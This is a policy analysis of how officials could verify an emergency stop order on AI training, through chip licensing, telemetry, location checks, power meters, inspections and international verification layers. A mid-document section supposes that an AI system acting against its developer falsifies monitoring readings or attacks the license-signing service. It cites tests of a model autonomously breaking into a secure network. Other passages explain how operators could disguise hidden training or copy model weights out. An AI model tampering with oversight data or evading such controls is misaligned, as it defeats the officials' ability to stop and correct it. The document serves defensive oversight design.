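In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed a hardware version that would be much harder to defeat. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" around the chip, each controlling a minor but essential operation, such as routing data. Each block would generate its own random number and wait for a signed reply. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat the work on each additional chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an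 H100. The design is based on published circuits but exists only on paper, and its security figures do not come from attacks on a finished chip.

In the hardware version, a block's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, which would help in an emergency. If officials cut the electricity to a building, turning it back on would not restart the training run, because every chip would need new permission first. In the 2024 version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, but it could start again with a license the owner had saved.

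Petrie's 2024 licensing design, however, turns chips on and off without regard to what they are doing. A regulator who withheld every license would stop a developer from serving customers as well as from training. The regulator could license only as many chips as the developer needed to serve customers, but the developer could use those for training instead. Officials don't need licensing to shut down a building they can enter, so it is mainly useful for chips they cannot find or reach.

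### What could go wrong with licensing

The most ordinary danger is an outage. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licenses by satellite or by hand. But each extra day also gives a disobedient developer another day of computing, so a longer grace period for honest users means a slower emergency stop.

The licensing service would also have to issue licenses constantly. Petrie assumes two licenses a day for each block. With a thousand blocks per chip and a million chips, that is 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 every second. The signing keys would therefore be in constant use, so their holder could not keep them locked in a vault and take them out only once a month.

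Anyone who copied those keys could issue unlimited licenses and make the stop order meaningless, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Keeping more backups makes the keys harder to destroy but easier to steal. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each license. If six out of nine regulators had to sign, a thief would need six keys. But four regulators could then halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and so could an attacker who knocked four of them offline.

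The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes built-in access for governments, objected to the 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act partly because a flaw in a function that can disable chips might remain in old chips after the manufacturer had fixed it in new ones. Offline licensing partly answers this objection because it has no remote "off" command for an attacker to use. An attacker would have to block the supply of new licenses until the existing ones ran out, which would give operators time to respond. But an attacker could still exploit a flaw in the licensing circuit to halt a chip immediately.

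Governments could misuse licensing even if no one attacks the system. A regulator that can stop dangerous training can also stop a company it dislikes, or threaten a foreign country's data centers during a trade dispute. O'Gara and colleagues warn about this concentration of power. Petrie would keep chip manufacturers out of licensing decisions because of their commercial interests, but leaves open which governments or agencies should decide.

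Foreign buyers would probably find licensing much harder to accept than a ping. A ping might embarrass a Malaysian cloud company, but a missing license would shut it down, and the company would need Washington's approval for as long as it owned the chips. Shared control might reassure foreign buyers, though a country that expected to be outvoted would have little reason to join. Congress has shown no interest in licensing either. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act included a disclaimer that it was not an instruction to require kill switches.

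### If the AI system tampers with the reports

AI systems, as well as people, could falsify readings. In some emergencies, the government may have ordered the stop because an AI system is acting against its developer's wishes. An honest developer may then pass on false readings because the system altered them first, and an official who trusted the developer would have no reason to doubt them.

Recent tests suggest that some AI systems are able to break into the kind of network where reporting software runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that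 the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months building the network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The tests did not involve chip telemetry, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A leading developer would presumably have people watching. But the models in the tests began as outsiders, whereas a model that writes code or manages servers for its own developer may already have some of the access it needs. Altering the output of one monitoring program is also a smaller job than taking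 over a company's network. Because the institute told the models to break in, the results are evidence only of ability and don't show that a model would try.

An official who thinks tampering is possible should trust each kind of reading according to what an AI system would have to control to change it. Power and utilization figures from software on the server would be the least reliable, because administrator access would probably be enough to change them. A signed firmware report would be better, since falsifying it would require a security flaw in the chip or a stolen key. A hard distance limit would be better still, because a model that controlled every computer in the data center could stop the chips from answering but could not make a signal travel faster than light. To falsify the limit, it would have to obtain the chips' keys or break into the landmark servers, which are ordinary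 computers on the internet.

Licensing has a similar weakness. A model could not keep using a chip whose license had run out, but it might attack the service that issues licenses, which has to be online to sign thousands of them a second. Petrie's proposals for protecting the signing keys with special hardware and several independent approvals would matter even more against a model than against a human thief.

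The safest readings would come from equipment that the AI system cannot reach through any network, such as an inspector's own meter on the building's power supply, with a person reading the display. Such a meter would be most useful if the order required a complete shutdown.

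## What officials would see during an emergency stop order

Suppose the US government orders an American developer to stop a training run on 100,000 chips and switch them all off. If every system described so far were installed and working, the official in charge could tell within minutes whether the developer had begun to comply, and within about a day whether those chips were off. Checking whether somebody had resumed the run on other chips would take at least a week, and the answer would be much less certain.

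The case rests on these assumptions:

- The chips are on one campus, eight to a server, and perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, as in the earlier estimate.
- The campus draws 150 megawatts (MW) during training, 40 MW with every chip on but idle, and 5 MW with every chip off. Each chip in training therefore adds about 1.45 kilowatts.
- Every chip is in a registry and enrolled in a service like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which reports power and utilization once a minute.
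- A landmark server near the campus checks each chip's identity and distance once a day.
- The government has its own power meter on the campus, and its inspectors can get there in six hours.

These assumptions are generous, because Nvidia says its service now covers only slightly more chips in total than this one campus has.

### Before the order

An official who first looks at the campus after issuing the order will not know its normal readings. The baseline should include a list matching serial numbers to racks, a month or so of telemetry, and the power draw in each of the three states above. A planned maintenance shutdown is a good time to record it, because the official can see the sequence in which the signals disappear when nobody is hiding anything.

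The power meter needs advance preparation to detect training by its rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues recommend that a real verifier set the detector's alarm threshold using readings taken in the same building when no training is running. These readings can't be taken in the middle of a months-long training run, so someone must record them before the run begins or during a break.

Hardware can also produce rhythms. On an Nvidia A100, the card's power management caused an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied, which overlaps with the range the researchers expect from fine-tuning. They suggest keeping a list of these hardware rhythms for each building, as gravitational-wave physicists do for their detectors. The list should be secret, because an operator who learned its contents could time its training to match a rhythm on it.

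### How old the latest reading is

If the landmark checks each chip once every T hours and spreads the checks evenly over that time, the age of a chip's latest reading is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The average age is T/2, or 12 hours for daily checks.

| Time between checks | Average age of latest reading | Chips checked in the first hour | Operations the cluster performs in the average age |
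|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | About 4,200 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| One hour | 30 minutes | All 100,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| One minute | 30 seconds | All 100,000 | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

An hour after the order, about 96 percent of the chips' latest location readings would still date from before it. Officials could be reassured by a display showing 100,000 chips with valid readings, even though almost none of those readings would be relevant to compliance.

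The 4,200 new readings are still a large sample. A random sample of 299 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent of them (see the sampling table for inspections), and daily checks would reach that number in a little over four minutes. This works only if the owner cannot predict which chips will be checked next and the check can reveal training, which a location check cannot.

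*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, estimates that making most verification methods several times faster raises their cost by about the same factor. It also says that saving a few hours may be pointless if officials then need days to ask for explanations and decide what to do. That is reasonable for a treaty, but an emergency office should shorten both its deliberations and the interval between readings.

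### The first hour

If a stop order arrives at noon, the developer will probably want a few minutes to save the model, so chips that are still busy at 12:05 are weak evidence of defiance. By about 12:15, telemetry should show utilization near zero and each chip's power draw falling to its idle level. The counters that Rahman and Tajdari used would be enough to show this, and every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 can supply them without special configuration.

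The meter should show the campus's power draw falling from 150 MW toward 40 MW, and then toward 5 MW as staff switch the servers off. If the telemetry matches the meter, the official can leave the electricity on and wait for the inspectors. If the telemetry shows idle chips but the meter still reads 150 MW, the official should rely on the meter and prepare to have the utility cut the power.

At this stage, location signals are useful only for showing that a chip is on, since a chip must be on to answer a challenge. If the developer reports at 12:45 that every chip is off but some keep answering, something is wrong. As compliance improves, fewer chips will answer, so the location system will appear to be working less well.

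Waiting an hour for better evidence would let a disobedient developer perform about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.3 percent of a 10²⁶ run. If the government is worried about what the finished model could do, that delay is worth accepting to avoid cutting power by mistake. But an hour may be far too long if the concern is what the model is already doing. The official should also put little trust in telemetry in that case, because the model might have altered it.

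### When 60,000 chips fall silent

At 12:40, 40,000 chips report that they are idle and the other 60,000 stop reporting. The owner may have switched those 60,000 off, as ordered, or disconnected them and kept training.

Suppose that before looking at any readings, the official gave an 85 percent chance that the developer would have switched these chips off by now, a 10 percent chance that it would have disconnected them and kept training, and a 5 percent chance that it would have kept training with the connection open. Silence rules out the last possibility and is certain under the other two. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the chips are off is now

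0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89.

The increase from 85 to 89 percent comes entirely from ruling out the open connection. The odds of "switched off" against "disconnected and still running" remain 8.5 to 1 after the silence, and sixty thousand missing reports do no more to distinguish between those two cases than six would.

The last readings before the chips stop reporting might help the official a little in telling an honest shutdown from a dishonest one. In an orderly shutdown the job stops first, so most chips report idle power before they go offline. If the official expects to see this in 80 percent of honest shutdowns and 40 percent of dishonest ones, the odds that the shutdown is honest double to 17 to 1. They do not rise further because a dishonest operator could pause the job for two minutes before pulling the cable, or falsify the readings.

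The power meter is much more informative. The campus should draw about 19 MW with 60,000 chips off and 40,000 idle, and about 106 MW with the 60,000 still training. If a reading near 19 MW has a 95 percent chance of appearing when the chips are off and a 5 percent chance when they are running (to allow for a faulty meter or a hidden power supply), it multiplies the odds that they are off by 0.95/0.05 = 19, from 8.5 to 1 to about 160 to 1.

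The table repeats the calculation for an operator abroad whom the official trusts much less. The starting probabilities are 30 percent that the chips are off, 60 percent that they are running but disconnected, and 10 percent that they are running with the connection open. The table also includes the operator's own meter, which is assumed to show a false low reading 60 percent of the time if the chips are running.

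| Evidence | Chance the chips are off, US developer | Chance the chips are off, operator abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 85% | 30% |
| Silence | 89% | 33% |
| Silence and a low reading on the operator's meter | 93% | 44% |
| Silence and a low reading on the government's meter | 99% | 90% |
| Silence and a high reading on the government's meter | 31% | 3% |

Another official would start from different guesses and get different percentages. But silence would have the same effect on the odds between "off" and "disconnected" whatever the starting guesses, and the gap between the two meters will be large wherever the operator has a reason to cheat. A high reading at the American campus should lead to an urgent visit instead of an accusation, because the official would still see almost a one in three chance that the company had complied and the meter was wrong.

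The calculation assumes the 60,000 chips are either all running or all off, but the developer might switch off most of them and keep a few thousand running. The meter can also help detect this, because a reading of 26 MW instead of 19 MW would leave enough unexplained power for about 5,000 chips.

### Where the meter goes and what else is running

A meter on the grid connection would miss electricity generated on the campus, including by the backup generators that data centers keep. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), the Energy Secretary authorized the grid operator PJM on May 18 to direct data centers' backup generators to run as a last resort. While the generators ran, the grid meter could show little or no power use even with every chip still working. The stop-order meter therefore has to sit between the servers and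 all their power sources, including batteries.

A complete shutdown is also much easier to check than a partial one. In the other study of power metering by Kimpson and colleagues, the energy that a cheat could divert to hidden work sets this limit on the number of hidden operations:

H ≤ [(r₁ − r₀)D + E] / r

D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy each of them might plausibly take, E is the uncertainty in the energy used for cooling and other overheads, and r is the least energy a hidden operation could take. More declared work can conceal more hidden work. When the order forbids all work, D is zero and only the uncertainty about overheads remains.

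Even if the campus secretly used all of the final 5 MW for chips, it could run only about 3,400 of them, which would need nearly 14 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the order let the developer use 40,000 chips to serve customers, the developer could claim that those chips were fully busy when they drew only 60 percent of their full power. The difference of 23 MW could run 16,000 more chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. A sensible order would confine the permitted work to one building with its own meter and require the other buildings to shut down.

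### The first day

The inspectors arrive at about 6 p.m. They check that the meter's seals are intact, confirm that the breakers feeding the server halls are open, and lock them. They then switch on a sample of the powered-down chips and test their signatures, as in an export inspection, to rule out dummy chips. The same sample size of 299 would be enough, with each chip in a different server.

Officials should also talk to the staff separately and ask when the job stopped, who stopped it, where the latest saved copy is, and who has had access to it since noon.

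The last question may be the most important. If the saved training state takes up 14 terabytes, which is plausible for a trillion-parameter model, and the campus has an outside connection of 100 gigabits per second, copying everything would take about 19 minutes. Someone could have sent a complete copy to another continent before the official finished the first round of telephone calls, and no reading from the 100,000 chips would reveal it. Network logs might show the transfer, if the order required the developer to preserve them.

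If the order allows some customer service, the meter will need hours to find training hidden within that service. When a simulated operator disguised training by varying the work in each step, Kimpson and colleagues' detector flagged 68 percent of runs within an hour, 95 percent within three hours and all within six. It flagged only 44 percent within an hour and 75 percent within six when the operator used the most effective version of this disguise. The detector found undisguised training even when the run used only a fifth of the power, but the researchers did not test a small run that was also disguised.

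By Tuesday noon, the official should be able to decide whether the developer has obeyed the order at this campus. If the breakers are locked, the meter reads 5 MW and the sampled chips are genuine, the government can tell other governments that these 100,000 chips have stopped, but not yet that the run has stopped everywhere.

### The first week

For the rest of the week, the government has to keep the campus shut down and look for the run elsewhere. Locks and a meter may be enough to enforce the shutdown, and cameras could help. Avellar and Grunewald describe two precedents. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nobody was conducting forbidden tests. Monitoring a stop order would be a similar task. Nuclear inspectors also have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to form a virtual fence around guarded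 objects, so anyone trying to cheat would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once.

The search should begin with chips the developer already controls or rents. Daily checks will have reached every enrolled chip several times by then, so the official can see which clusters have stopped responding, moved or become unusually busy since noon on Monday. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends first excluding computers that could not support a large training run, which would let a small staff ignore millions of ordinary machines during a one-week search.

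The official would have some time to search. If half of a 10²⁶ run remained and the developer resumed it on 20,000 chips, it would need about 36 days to finish, so finding the cluster in the second or third week would still be worthwhile. A bigger cluster would finish sooner but should also be easier to find.

At the end of the week, the government must keep the campus shut down, let some chips return to customer service, or widen the order. If the search has found nothing, the official can report that no known cluster has taken over the run. To report that no cluster at all has done so, the official would need to know about all the chips that are not enrolled.

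### Three different settings

Location data adds the least in the case described so far. The government already knew the address, the registry listed the chips, and a chip on the campus is just as likely to reply when it is idle as when it is training. The official still needs to learn how the developer is using the chips, and almost all of that information comes from telemetry, the meter and the visit. A perfect location system could have changed Monday afternoon's decisions only by showing that some chips were still on.

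Location matters more when the operator is abroad and uncooperative, but mainly before the order. Earlier checks could establish that 100,000 chips were near a certain city, so diplomats would know which government to call. Once the operator disconnects the chips, the landmark gets no new readings. Officials may have no meter at the site and no right to enter it, and may need to rely on the local utility, intelligence or infrared satellite images. Baker and colleagues regard such images as a supplement that a determined state could evade.

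An agreement made in advance could at least specify how to interpret silence. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The official still would not know whether the chips were running, but pulling the cable would no longer bring an advantage. They also suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their own territory. If one of them failed to report a cluster of this size, that would be some evidence of complicity.

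A stop order is hardest to verify when a run is spread over several sites. Suppose the developer uses five sites of 20,000 chips each, and the official is 95 percent sure that each site is off. If the five judgments are independent, the chance that all five sites are off is only 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Location data is most useful in this case because it helps officials work out which buildings to watch and whether chips are leaving them, but it doesn't cover unenrolled chips.

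Old, unenrolled chips may also become more useful to a cheat over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a defense of its terms, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run that took 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 the year after, so more sites would be worth watching.

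### Six ways to verify an agreement

A stop order that covered both the United States and China would need evidence that each government could accept from the other. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the options and interviewed 18 experts, divide the problem into four checks: that companies' declarations about their computing are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centers are doing no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden. A cheater would target the check that is easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. A locked campus passes the first three checks but provides no evidence about whether clusters are hidden elsewhere.

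They then propose six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle perform all four checks.

| Layer | What it could add in the stop-order case | Could officials use it at short notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | No, current versions are probably breakable |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether thousands of chips are still exchanging training data | Only if already installed |
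| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for the power used | A simple meter, yes; full accounting, no |
| Whistleblower programs | A copied model or a hidden cluster | Yes, though trust takes time to build |
| Interviews with staff | Conflicting accounts of what happened after the order | Yes, with legal access |
| National intelligence | Activity at sites nobody declared | Yes, for countries that already have the capability |

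(The middle column applies their layers to this case, and the right-hand column partly reflects their view that only the methods involving people need little preparation.)

Relying on people is sensible for the near future. Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and some of them would probably know if the run had continued. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. But those papers are from 2023 and 2024, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people a developer needs. A company could also tell only a few loyal employees that the run was continuing.

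These layers are mostly proposals. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to break them. In one relevant pilot, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. It showed that rivals might be able to check a model confidentially, which is a different task from confirming that 100,000 chips are off. The plan from Baker and colleagues also concerns thousands of chips used for months, so it was not designed to give an answer the same day.

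One proposal for handling ambiguous evidence starts with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation and then more intrusive access, such as letting inspectors read code. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a country switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a shutdown as the last resort when states do not trust chip monitoring. States would switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That the chips are off would be the easiest claim to verify, but their owners would lose all the income from serving customers.

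Inspectors need an answer sooner when a cheat could gain an advantage faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a country that trails the leader by six months and secretly breaks a shared pause. The country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years in, because both countries keep adding chips. In this example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

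Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and they depend on assumed payoffs and rates of progress. They still suggest that an agreement between rivals could tolerate readings a day or even a week old, at least at first, as long as inspectors eventually find the hidden cluster. Gan also applies his test to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would declare their chips, allow audits and pause frontier development for five years. That is almost twice as long as the pause lasts in his example, even when monitoring costs half as much. An official handling an emergency has a different problem when the run itself is the danger.

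### What has to be ready

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for stopping or restricting AI development and finds that all of them need substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, data center monitoring or limits on manufacturing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to check chips' use, assuming that inspectors have already located the vast majority of chips and are monitoring them. No government has done this, and none could do it in the week after an order.

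Enrollment and the registry come first because they take the longest. Developers could voluntarily enroll the largest American sites and agree to report every minute once a stop order arrives. The Chip Security Act would not require this because it covers exports.

Of everything officials need during an emergency stop, legal access is the most likely to be missing. They need authority to order the shutdown, enter the campus, install a meter, see network logs and question staff. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives regulatory authority equal weight with technical containment and tracing in its design for a "pause button". This seems right, because one-minute telemetry would be useless if a judge took three days to approve a search. The Energy Department's order to PJM shows that federal emergency powers can extend to data centers' equipment, but the order concerned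 electricity supply and gives no obvious authority over what the chips compute. A contract signed in advance might be quicker than a new law, but it would bind only developers willing to sign.

Someone also has to monitor the data, and staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and illness are included. Three desks, for telemetry, power and location, would need 15 people and cost about $3.6 million a year at the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 per person. That is more staff than the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to add for the entire Chip Security Act.

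Finally, the government should rehearse during planned maintenance shutdowns. The developer would switch off some halls and disconnect others without switching them off, and the officials would try to work out which was which. Avellar and Grunewald similarly think that verifying chip exports would be a good way to test methods that international agreements might later need. The Bayesian calculation above assumed that the meter gives a misleading reading 5 percent of the time, but nobody has measured that rate. If the officials read the meter correctly in 20 rehearsals out of 20, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent. They would need 59 rehearsals without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that it was below 5 percent.
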